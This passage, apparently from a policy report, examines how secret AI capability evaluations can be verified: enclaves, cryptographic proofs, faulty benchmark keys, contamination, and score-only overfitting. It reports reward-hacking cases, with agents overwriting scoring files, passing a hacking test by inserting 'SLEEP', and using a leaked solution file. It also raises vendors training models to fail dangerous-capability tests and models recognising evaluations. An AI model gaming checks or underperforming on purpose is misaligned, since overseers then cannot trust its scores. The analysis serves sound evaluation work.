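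Trask and colleagues also admit that outsiders couldn't exactly rebuild the enclave's operating system, and that Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. This matters because enclave security assumes that the cloud company and the chip maker won't work together against the user, and in this trial the cloud company was also the vendor. The set-up probably protects well against items leaking into training data by accident, but less well against a vendor determined to read them. Running the enclave on another company's cloud would help with that.

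An enclave's overhead depends heavily on the hardware. On GPUs, the chips that normally run large models, Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5%, citing Nvidia's engineers. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, had to use ordinary processors because their Amazon enclaves didn't support GPUs. They ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The same compressed model cost $2.61 on ordinary processors without an enclave, and the uncompressed model cost $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave roughly doubled the cost, and the rest of the difference came from not having a GPU. The compressed model also scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge benchmark, against 58.9% for the uncompressed one, though the two also ran with different context sizes. A drop like that in a test for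 dangerous abilities could put a model below the threshold.

Google's trial ran on a single H100, but the largest models need many chips, and the 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between chips could leak information about the model. Enclaves have other known weaknesses. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks in which researchers exploited patterns in encrypted memory, sent malicious interrupts or caused the processor to misidentify where it had stored data. Attestation lets users refuse a version with a known flaw, but the questions may already have leaked by the time the flaw is discovered. Running the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers would make the score easier to trust, but a flaw in any one of them could expose both the model and the questions.

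None of these pilots used classified items. CAISI is looking into the approach. In March 2026 it signed a research agreement with OpenMined that covers tests where national security requires secrecy, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). The approach might suit a classified data centre, where the building would protect the items from the vendor and the enclave would stop the government from copying the weights. Protecting the weights might persuade a reluctant vendor to take part, but the government would still need enough suitable chips.

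### Proving a score with cryptography

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied such proofs to benchmark scores. The vendor first publishes a commitment, a value that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. Write W for the weights, C for the commitment, x₁ to xₙ for the items and s for the score. The vendor then runs the items and proves a statement of this form:

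*There are weights W such that Commit(W) = C, and the model with weights W scores s on x₁, …, xₙ.*

Software turns the model's calculations into a very large system of equations, and the vendor proves that it knows a solution. Anyone with C, the items, the scoring rule and s can check the proof without seeing W. A vendor that used a different model or altered an answer couldn't produce a valid proof without breaking the underlying cryptography.

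This solves only part of the problem, because the vendor runs the model and sees every item. South and colleagues assume that the inputs are public. An evaluator could use the method for items it is willing to retire after one test. If the vendor commits to its weights before it receives the items, the evaluator knows that the vendor didn't train the tested model on them afterwards.

Slowness used to be the main objection. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on ways to check a model's output with less computation, cites a system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters (weights). Proof systems have since become much faster. *Sable* (2026) presents a new one and compares its speed with that of two others, zkLLM and FlashProve, in picoseconds (trillionths of a second). The last column below applies those rates to a hypothetical model that uses 100 billion parameters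 for each token.

| System | Tested on | Picoseconds per parameter and token | Zero-knowledge? | Time to prove 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | LLaMA-2-13B, on an A100 chip | 30.2 | Yes | About 50 minutes |
| *Sable* | Qwen2.5-32B, on a faster chip | 0.48–0.75 | No | 48–75 seconds |
| FlashProve | A much larger model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, on an H100 | 0.56 (counting only parameters in use) | Yes | 56 seconds |

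Part of the improvement comes from faster chips. Long tests would also take more time per token than these rates suggest, because FlashProve's figure is for texts of 1,024 tokens, and the work of relating each token to all the earlier ones grows with length. If a model used a million tokens while trying to break into a network, the proof would take nearly 16 hours on one machine at FlashProve's rate, plus the time added by the extra length. A government could do that for an important test, though probably not for every attempt at every item. The proof would cover only the model's calculations, so the evaluator would still need a trustworthy record of what happened on the network.

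Weaker proofs are much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the vendor commits to a record of the whole calculation, then reveals one path through it for checking. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and the check about 12, while zkLLM needs 388 seconds to prove a run of Llama-2-7B. But the vendor has to reveal some of its weights, and checking one path can miss a change elsewhere.

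### Whether the tested model is the one on sale

Even a carefully run test can give a misleading score if its items are flawed. An enclave or a proof will certify a score even when the answer key is wrong. A sound test also doesn't guarantee that the vendor will later sell the same model. NIST's face-recognition agreement explicitly allows developers to submit software that isn't commercially available. The US programme accepts models still in development, and any further training before release will change the weights.

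The evaluator can hash the weights during the test and publish the hash as a fingerprint of the model, with or without the score. If the vendor later releases the weights, anyone can hash the file and compare. Customers of a closed model can't hash its weights, so the vendor could quote the right hash while running a different model. Schnabl and colleagues address this by running the commercial service in an enclave too. The enclave hashes the weights that the vendor loads and stops if they don't match the audited version. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the tested model and its score.

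The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the weights or the items, so an agency willing to disclose that it had tested the model could publish one even for a classified test.

Comparing hashes shows whether a model's weights have changed, but not by how much. Compressing a model to make it cheaper to run changes the hash, and so does a small safety fix. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, an enclave compresses the model and signs a statement that the smaller version came from the original, though the smaller version's abilities may still differ. Additional training is harder to deal with because someone has to decide how much of it calls for a new test.

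The fingerprint also needs to cover the model's standing instructions, filters and tools, because a vendor can use them to change the model's behaviour without changing the weights. Microsoft already offers something similar on Azure. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the service, which runs a model in an enclave under a public policy that lists the approved versions of the model, its standing instructions and the software that runs it.

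## Trusting a score that outsiders cannot reproduce

Certifying which model earned a score doesn't rule out errors in the answer key or the marking program. With a public benchmark, anyone outside the testing body can look for such errors by downloading the items, rerunning the test and comparing results. A secret evaluation lacks most of this external reproducibility.

People who repeat a test can find errors in the answer key and scoring rules that reject good work or accept bad work. They may discover that the evaluator prompted the model poorly and so understated its ability. They can also compare the announcement with the data and notice overstated claims.

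### Faults in public benchmarks

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of the recent audits. An AI agent read 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and compared each task's instructions with its software and marking rules. It reported major faults, which make a task unsolvable, in 25.7% of the tasks. Experts reviewed 56 of these findings from well-known benchmarks and fully confirmed 73%, so the true share may be closer to a fifth, though the agent also missed some faults. The reported rate was 13.2% in mathematics, where most answers are numbers, and 42.2% in safety, which includes tests of hacking ability. About half of the problems in the safety group came from the marking.

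Wrong answer keys turn up even in simple multiple-choice tests. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) relabelled part of MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, tracing questions to their original sources where possible. Wang and colleagues put the error rate of the resulting subset, MMLU-Redux, at 6.49%. According to *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, wrong keys in the Arabic counterpart of MMLU limit the score a model can realistically reach to about 96%.

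The answers to harder questions are more difficult to check. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in many subjects. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, compared the exam's chemistry and biology answers with the published literature and found about 29% of them wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The answer key gave oganesson, but scientists have made only a few atoms of it, and it probably isn't a gas. The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the whole solution. Scale AI, one of the exam's creators, then ran its own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, and its experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25%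 when the review counted every answer that at least one expert disputed.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*, keeping 668 questions unchanged, correcting 1,143 and marking the other 689 as uncertain. Some corrections only changed the worked solution, which doesn't affect the score, and the reviewers lacked the expertise to judge some of the uncertain questions, so these counts don't show how many answers were wrong. Still, models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average after the corrections.

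Tests of agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) need more elaborate scoring than an answer key. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had flawed scoring, and seven had tasks that a model could pass without the ability being tested or fail despite having it. In the airline part of τ-bench, a customer-service test, 38% of the tasks were impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The scoring program counted these as solved if the bookings stayed the same, so an agent that did nothing scored 38% and beat an agent built on GPT-4o. In another benchmark, an agent could score 100% by overwriting the files used to score its work.

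Zhu and colleagues also worked on a hacking test, CVE-Bench, in which an agent attacks web applications with known flaws. In one type of attack, the intruder tells a database to pause whenever a guess about its contents is right, and works out the contents from the delays. The scoring program looked only for the pause command, SLEEP, in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query. This inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points. Another mistake let agents reach a forbidden server through a shortcut on the internal network. The researchers noticed it because agents kept passing that task in trial runs. A classified hacking test needs the same kind of scoring program.

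Scoring can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 programming tasks that its o3 model often failed. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found material faults in 59.4% of them. In one task, the hidden tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so correct programs that used a different name failed. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the company later audited SWE-Bench Pro too, estimated that about 30% of its 731 tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation.

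Poor prompting is hard to distinguish from a lack of ability. Zhu and colleagues cite one case in which a scoring program's unstated assumptions about answer format lowered scores by 5.3%. They also found that 13 of the 46 tasks in the web-browsing part of OSWorld no longer worked because the websites had changed, and that the leading open-source agent scored 28 points too low.

Several of these audits started from tasks that models had failed, which is an efficient way to find faults that lower scores but misses faults that raise them. The audit in *Jais 3*, for example, can't detect a defect in an item that every model gets "right". In 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the fault that OpenAI's engineers cited most often was tests too weak to catch incomplete work. The company's AI-assisted review put the figure at 4.1%. Published error rates probably understate how often a benchmark gives credit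 for incorrect work.

### How many of these faults a closed team would find

Nobody has published a count of flawed tasks for a classified test, so the evidence is indirect. SWE-bench Verified is a worrying example because its tasks had already been carefully reviewed. In 2024 three experts independently checked each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. A later audit of 138 of those 500 found at least 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the full set, that the experts' review had not removed. OpenAI ran the audit because progress had slowed at around 80% and it wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were the cause. An evaluator who has run a secret test on only a few models may never get a similar sign that the tasks need checking.

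In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found much the same with ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks. Its creators and nine specialists had already reviewed the tasks several times, but an AI auditor found 12 more defects, all of which the creators confirmed. In one task, the instructions named one data file and the reference solution used another. Tu and colleagues suggest that people who write a task have trouble seeing what they left out, because they already know how they solved it. A closed team that checks only its own items has the same problem.

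AI auditors help find faults in benchmark tasks, and a closed team could use them. Tu and colleagues tested theirs on 50 bioinformatics tasks that experts had re-reviewed. Five models working together found 83.3% of the faults the experts had identified, for under $15. Wang and colleagues' agent found 14 of 21 faults that the maintainers of another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2, had independently set out to fix.

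A closed team with good tools might find between two-thirds and five-sixths of the faults that experts would recognise. This is a rough guess, and probably too high, since nobody can count the faults that everyone missed. The evaluator would also have to run the auditor on a classified network, and ideally wouldn't use a model from the vendor whose product is being tested.

Audits have bugs too. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) includes a log of mistakes in its own checks. One check was supposed to reformat the questions to see whether scores held up, but it left every question on multiple-choice benchmarks unchanged, so the scores would have looked perfectly stable. Readers can see the mistake and the repair because the log is public, but in a classified audit only cleared staff could.

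### Two ways to get a threshold wrong

Suppose a model becomes a covered frontier model if it solves at least 50% of the items, and a certain model would solve 45% of all possible items of that kind. On a 100-item test, chance typically moves its score up or down by about 5 points (the standard error is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 100), or roughly 0.05). The model has about an 18% chance of getting 50 or more right and being wrongly designated. On 400 items, the standard error is half as large, and the chance falls to about 2.5%. A model with a true rate of 55% could also wrongly avoid designation, which would happen about 13% of the time on 100 items and 2% of the time on 400.

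These figures assume that the items are independent. If the 400 items are 100 hacking problems in four versions each, a model that can solve one version will usually solve the other three, and the test may provide little more information than 100 independent items would.

Adding items doesn't help if the answer key is wrong. Suppose a model truly solves 95% of the tasks, but 10% of the keys are wrong, and the model never happens to give the wrong answer that the key demands. It will score 0.95 × 0.90, or about 85.5%, and slip under a threshold of 90%. More generally, the expected score is

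*s = p(1 − e) + me*

where *p* is the share of tasks the model truly solves, *e* is the share of wrong keys, and *m* is the chance that the model matches a wrong key. In the example *m* is zero.

If the share of wrong keys stays the same, a larger test makes the evaluator more confident in the wrong verdict. With ten wrong keys among 100 items, a model that is right 95% of the time can reach 90% only by getting the other 90 items right, which has a chance of about 1% (0.95⁹⁰). With 40 wrong keys among 400 items, the chance of reaching 90% is about one in a hundred million.

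An error rate of 10% is realistic, since it lies between the figures for MMLU and for the science questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Zhai and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro scored 40.4% on the original exam and 48.2% on the corrected one, while Claude Opus 4.6 went from 39.0% to 46.8%. Both models would have fallen below a 45% threshold because of faults in the exam.

In a test for dangerous abilities, wrong answer keys and overly strict scoring make a model look safer than it is. A scoring program that accepts failed attacks, as CVE-Bench's did, could get a harmless model restricted. The two kinds of error may partly cancel out, but an evaluator has no reason to expect that.

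### "Broke into" or "identified vulnerabilities"

Outsiders can catch an exaggerated claim only if they have something to compare it with. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia said that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command.

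Finley (2026) gives a milder account in the Associated Press story *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (23 June). An unnamed US official said that Anthropic and intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly sensitive government systems, and that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours. The official said this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

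Finding a vulnerability is very different from breaking into a system. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker might be able to use. To break in, the attacker also needs a working way to exploit it, and often a way past other defences.

Warner's version spread further. He was repeating what he said Rudd had told him, but when The Express Tribune carried Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* (2026), a line under the headline attributed the words directly to the NSA chief. Constantin's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) was more careful and made clear that this was a planned exercise, not an outside attack.

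Neither account is strong evidence. Warner spoke on the record, but was repeating what he had heard from others. The official may have known more, but was anonymous and may have wanted to play down weaknesses in government systems. To settle the matter, an agency would have to disclose how many systems it tested, how many the model got into, what access the model had at the start and how much people helped it. It could probably give most of this as numbers, without naming a system or describing a flaw.

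Finley also reports that more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote a letter asking the government to lift its restrictions on Anthropic's models. They called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Many of them used other models for the same work, so they had grounds for the comparison, but they could not check what Mythos did on the classified systems.

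### CAISI's unpublished tests of DeepSeek

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro is a less extreme case, because the centre published the results and kept only some of the items private. NIST reported that the Chinese model was about eight months behind the leading US models, based on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To avoid contamination, CAISI included two held-out sets: the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning test, and PortBench, a software engineering test that CAISI built itself. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking challenges, DeepSeek's model scored 32% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71%.

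One online critic pointed out that two of the widest gaps between the models were on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, which the critic described as CAISI's own benchmarks. The critic thought the likelier explanation was that DeepSeek had tuned its model to public benchmarks and did worse on questions it hadn't seen. But a suspicious reader could also say that the US government had found US models to be the best on tests that only the US government can run. Even honest evaluators will bias the comparison if they look harder for bugs when a model they expect to do well gets a low score. The critic wouldn't have been surprised if Chinese testers had reached the opposite conclusion.

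Some facts count against the suspicion. NIST published findings that favour DeepSeek. For example, it found that V4 was more cost-efficient on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive US model in the comparison. DeepSeek's weights are also public, so a sceptic can run the model on the public benchmarks and check CAISI's scores. If the scores hold up, that is some reason to trust the team's work on PortBench, though a bug in PortBench could still go unnoticed.

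Outsiders can't tell from the error margins whether the scoring was sound. CAISI's combined ability rating was 800 ± 28 for DeepSeek and 1,260 ± 28 for GPT-5.5, a gap far too large to be luck. But the margins would be just as narrow if PortBench's scoring program had a fault that hurt one model more than the other.

Publication also lets readers check what others write about a result. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, from May 2026, reports that CAISI found DeepSeek underperformed on accuracy, security and cost efficiency. The cost claim doesn't match NIST's figures for V4. The summary may refer to an earlier evaluation, but readers can look up the numbers. If officials did tell CAISI in June to pause publication, as the press reported, outsiders can't check claims about its newer work this way.

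### Substitutes inside the fence

An evaluator who can't give outsiders access to the test can have cleared staff do some of the checks outsiders would have done, and can let outsiders examine a harmless copy. The table shows which faults each substitute is likely to catch.

| Fault | Second cleared team with its own items | Blind rescoring | Unclassified twin test | Error bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
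| Wrong answer key | Yes, if there are enough wrong keys to shift the score | Only if the rescorers solve the items first | No | No |
| Faulty scoring program | Usually | Yes, where people can judge the recorded work | Yes | No |
| Weak prompting | Often | No | Yes | No |
| Luck with a small set of items | Partly | No | No | Yes |

A second cleared team would write its own items for the same abilities without seeing the first team's, then run them with its own prompts and scoring. If the two scores differ by more than chance can explain, at least one test is faulty or the two measure different things. This is the most thorough substitute for outside reproduction, and it costs about as much as the original test. Weapons laboratories already review each other's secret work similarly. The teams should have different managers and preferably different backgrounds, because people who trained together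 tend to make the same assumptions.

Two teams can also audit the same items. Zhai and colleagues had two groups of experts repair each faulty question independently, and other experts then decided on the final version. If the teams keep separate lists of faults, they can estimate how many both have missed. If one team finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 12 = 25. Together they have found 23, so about two remain. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The estimate will be too low if some faults are hard for everyone to see, which is likely when the auditors share a profession.

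In blind rescoring, a second group marks the recorded answers again without knowing which model gave them or how they were first marked. This takes little work, since nobody has to run the model again, and it guards against favouring one vendor. But a group that works from the same answer key will repeat the key's mistakes. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) documents errors that were in both the reference answers and the procedure for checking them, so the check couldn't find them. To avoid this, the rescorers should solve at least a sample of the items before they see the key.

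An unclassified twin is a public test by the same evaluator, with the same tools, settings and scoring program but harmless items. Outsiders can try to break it. If they discover that an agent gets credit just for typing SLEEP, the evaluator can correct the secret test as well. Outsiders can also try better prompts and report how much the score improves. However, vendors who want to game the secret test can study the public scoring program. The evaluator may have to leave a few sensitive tools out of the public test, and someone with a clearance should confirm that the two tests otherwise match.

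Error bars are the easiest of the four to provide. Even when the score and the threshold are both secret, an evaluator could publish how many standard errors apart they are. A model that passed by half a standard error might be worth testing again, while one that passed by six almost certainly didn't pass by luck.

Zhu and colleagues' checklist adds some precautions that take little effort. The evaluator can run an automatic solver that should pass every task, and investigate whenever models fail easy tasks or succeed only on hard ones. Running an agent that does nothing would have exposed the fault in τ-bench in an afternoon.

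### The UK institute's access to new models

The UK AI Security Institute comes closest to being a second team. It belongs to a different government and has typically tested models before release. Its staff also know how benchmarks fail, since several of them worked on Zhu and colleagues' checklist.

On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. Politico's unnamed sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". The companies had not replied to Kelly's questions by 25 September.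 It was Anthropic's second such case in a month, after Mythos 5.1.

The White House reportedly asked for a delay, not a permanent ban, so the institute may have received the models later. It could also use them as an ordinary customer once they were on sale, though with the safeguards on. But in both cases, the British testers could have caught a mistake by the American evaluators only after the companies had released the models.

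## Keeping secret questions clean over repeated use

Keeping a test secret makes it harder for models to memorise, although it also makes the test harder for outsiders to check. Researchers measure this benefit by comparing a model's scores on public items, which it may have seen in training, with its scores on fresh or private items of the same kind. A lower score on the fresh or private items might mean that the model had memorised the public ones, or just that the unseen items are harder.

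### How much memory adds to a score

Researchers can separate the two explanations by contaminating a model on purpose. *CoEval* (2026) trained a small model to memorise 200 public science questions. The model then scored 100% on those questions and 74% on 100 fresh ones, a gap of 26 points. But it had already scored about 10 points lower on the fresh questions before this training (53% against 62.5%), so memory accounts for only about 16 points of the gap. *CleanScore* (2026) trained four models on the exact wording of 100 test items and reports a gain of 25 points on those items. The models also improved on paraphrases of the items, so comparing scores on original and reworded items will understate contamination.

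Accidental contamination usually has a much smaller effect. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, to match the popular public test GSM8k. They checked that the two sets were similarly difficult. In 15 minutes, human testers solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new ones were if anything slightly easier. Two language models that predated GSM8k did about equally well on both sets. The most affected models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, but the leading models of the time showed almost no drop. Zhang and colleagues suspect that strong models had learned enough arithmetic not to need the memorised answers.

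*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compares scores on original and reworded items from four benchmarks, using published results for 47 models. To correct for difficulty, it subtracts the gap that a clean model showed, since on one benchmark even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the reworded items. After the correction, the median gap was zero, 95% of the gaps were below 3.5 points, and the largest was 16.4 points, for a Qwen model on GSM8k. The ranking of the models hardly changed (a correlation of 0.997), but inflation could still change whether a model's own score crosses a threshold. The models were mostly from 2024 or earlier. A newer benchmark, *GIM* (2026), has public and private halves, and ability estimates from the two correlate at about 0.97 across 47 model configurations, with no visible sign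 of inflated public scores.

Coding tests show larger gaps between public and private scores, but these gaps are harder to interpret. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 731 public tasks from open-source projects and 276 private tasks from start-up companies' code. The newest government comparison, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), includes a Chinese open-weight model's scores on the public SWE-bench Verified and on PortBench, CAISI's non-public test.

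| Comparison | Model | Public score | Private score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | GPT-5 | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 |
| | Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% | 33.6 |
| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 43.8% | 29.8 |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% | 26.4 |
| | Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6% | 80.1% | 9.5 |
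| | GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% | 3.0 |

Deng and colleagues attribute their gaps to the difficulty of company code. Opus 4.1's gap is less than two standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The test settings can change a score by more than any of these gaps. Sonnet 4 scored 42.7% on the same public tasks in another of their runs, apparently because that run didn't have the $2 spending limit. The researchers set aside another 858 tasks to check for memorisation later. These tasks come from different projects but resemble the public ones, so that comparison should be more informative.

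CAISI's two tests differ even more. In SWE-bench Verified, which is public, models fix bugs, while in PortBench, which is private, they rewrite a program in another language. GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public test and by 36 on the private one, which fits the suspicion that its developer tuned it to public benchmarks. But Opus 4.8 also drops by 26 points, so some of the gap probably comes from the difference in tasks. CAISI also ran the Chinese models on its own servers but sent its items to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, so if any PortBench items have leaked, the American companies are more likely to have benefited.

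CAISI found a similar pattern with DeepSeek V4, which lagged by eight months on the benchmarks CAISI had committed to before seeing the results, but by about two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report. This comparison can't distinguish memorized test questions from a vendor's habit of reporting the benchmarks on which its model does best.

*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) offers a partial workaround. The same coding agent solved 43.2% of the old SWE-bench tasks and about 19% of newly collected ones. Of the new tasks, it solved 22.96% of those from projects that had supplied tasks to the old benchmark and 18.89% of those from other projects. Familiarity with the projects therefore seems to account for about 4 points of the 24-point gap. The other 20 could arise because the agent remembered particular old tasks, because the new tasks were harder, or both.

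The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, meant the public and private sets of its first version to be equally hard, but later found signs that the public set was easier. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* lists contamination as one possible cause, along with small samples, solutions tuned to the public examples, and uncalibrated difficulty. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 75.7% on only 100 semi-private tasks, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), so its score has a standard error of about 4 points. When verifying outside submissions, ARC Prize now accepts public and semi-private scores that differ by up to 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on the better-calibrated ARC-AGI-2, and 15 on ARC-AGI-3, where the public tasks are harder.

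Accidental contamination probably adds a few points at most to a leading model's score on most tests, while deliberate training can add 16 to 25. Secrecy is therefore most valuable against a vendor that would cheat. In a test for dangerous abilities, a vendor that wants to avoid restrictions would instead train its model to fail the items. Accidental contamination raises the score and makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

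### Leaks that secrecy doesn't stop

The answer to a secret test question can become public even if the question stays secret. Suppose a classified question requires a model to break into an industrial controller through a flaw that only the government knows about. If the manufacturer later publishes a security notice about the flaw, the next model can learn the answer from the notice. Breaking in would still show that the model can use a published flaw, which may be dangerous enough, but would no longer show that it can discover one.

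Training can also prepare a model for a type of problem without exposing it to the private examples. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the reasoning of leading models still depends on how much relevant knowledge they gained in training, and that this creates "new forms of benchmark contamination". Hiding tasks was not enough to prevent this in ARC-AGI-2, which has 120 semi-private and 120 fully private tasks.

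Sometimes the evaluator leaks the answer during the test. NIST describes how CAISI accidentally left the solution to a hacking task in a configuration file, where the agents found it. Writing the task after the model's training had finished wouldn't have prevented this leak.

A company with a stake in the result may have the questions. FrontierMath is a test of very hard mathematics from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* discloses that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the questions, and could see the statements and solutions for all but 50. In a reply on the forum page *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said it had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on this material. It also acknowledged it should have insisted on being open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

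Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the questions. But even if it kept its promise, it could have used scores on them to choose between versions of a model. The 50 reserved questions are a useful but weak check. At a score of 50%, their standard error is about 7 points, so Epoch AI could easily miss an inflation of 10 points. Epoch AI has since revised the test, which now has 338 problems, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of them.

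Classified networks may soon have the same problem. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon planned to let AI companies train models on classified military data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the training would take place in accredited data centres, the Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would need clearances to access it. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* adds that the trained models would be separate versions for military use.

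German (2026) explains in *These startups are racing to make AI safe* that most secure systems currently let a model look up classified documents without learning from them. An analyst's assistant searches only the documents that the analyst may read. A model trained on the documents could reveal them to people without a need to know, and it could also have learned the answers to a classified test. If an evaluator based a question on an intelligence report about a foreign radar, and the training data included that report, the model might simply remember the answer.

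The need-to-know rule makes contamination hard to prevent, because the training team can't remove material related to items it isn't allowed to see. The evaluator could search the training data itself, but Xiao and Cheng note that searches for matching strings miss paraphrases, and two agencies will rarely describe the same radar in the same words. Items based on events after the training data ends would be safer. Even if a model only looks things up, the evaluator has to make sure the answers aren't in its document library.

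A model may also recognise that it is taking a test and behave differently, even if it has never seen the items.

### Cheating with nothing but scores

Adaptive reuse means scoring many versions of a model on the same items and choosing among them by score. It can fit a model to the test even if no item is revealed. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no items. Someone who has seen none of them fills in 400 answer sheets by tossing coins, and the evaluator returns a score for each.

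1. A random sheet has about 500 right answers, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 15.8. The average distance from 500 is about 0.8 standard deviations, or 12.6 answers.
2. When a sheet scores below 500, the guesser reverses every answer on it, so a sheet with 480 right answers becomes one with 520. The 400 sheets now average 512.6 right answers, which means that each is right on a given item about 51.3% of the time.
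3. The guesser makes a final sheet by taking a majority vote on each item. On average about 205 of the 400 sheets vote for the right answer, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 10.
4. The vote goes wrong when the number of right votes falls below 200, half a standard deviation under the average. On a normal curve this happens about 31% of the time, so the final sheet scores about 69%.

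The guesser still knows nothing about the subject and would score 50% on new items. The final score is roughly Φ(0.8√(*k*/*n*)) for *k* sheets and *n* items, where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal curve below *x* standard deviations from the mean. On 1,000 items, 10 sheets give about 53% and 100 give about 60%. A smaller test is easier to exploit, since 10 sheets give about 60% on 100 items.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe a slightly simpler attack that discards the below-average sheets instead of reversing them. With 400 sheets and 1,000 items, it would score about 64%. They simulated it on 12,000 answers, using 4,000 to calculate the scores. The combined sheet did well on those 4,000 but no better than chance on the other 8,000.

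Hiding the exact scores doesn't stop this attack, because the guesser only needs to know whether more than half the answers on each sheet were right. If the threshold were 50%, a pass or fail result would be enough. The guesser could also flip every answer on the final sheet to score about 31%, which a vendor trying to avoid restrictions would want.

An evaluator who read the answers would probably notice a model that was guessing at random, and hacking tasks rarely have just two possible answers. A more realistic danger is that a vendor submits many versions of a model and picks the one with the score it wants. If 20 versions would each truly solve 50% of such tasks, and their luck is independent, the best will score about 53% on 1,000 items and the worst about 47%. If the threshold is near 50%, that difference could change the verdict. The real spread would usually be smaller, because versions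 of the same model tend to succeed and fail on the same items.

Reuse doesn't always do much damage. Blum and Hardt also examined a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. The 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions, yet the scores showed little sign of fitting to the test.

### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

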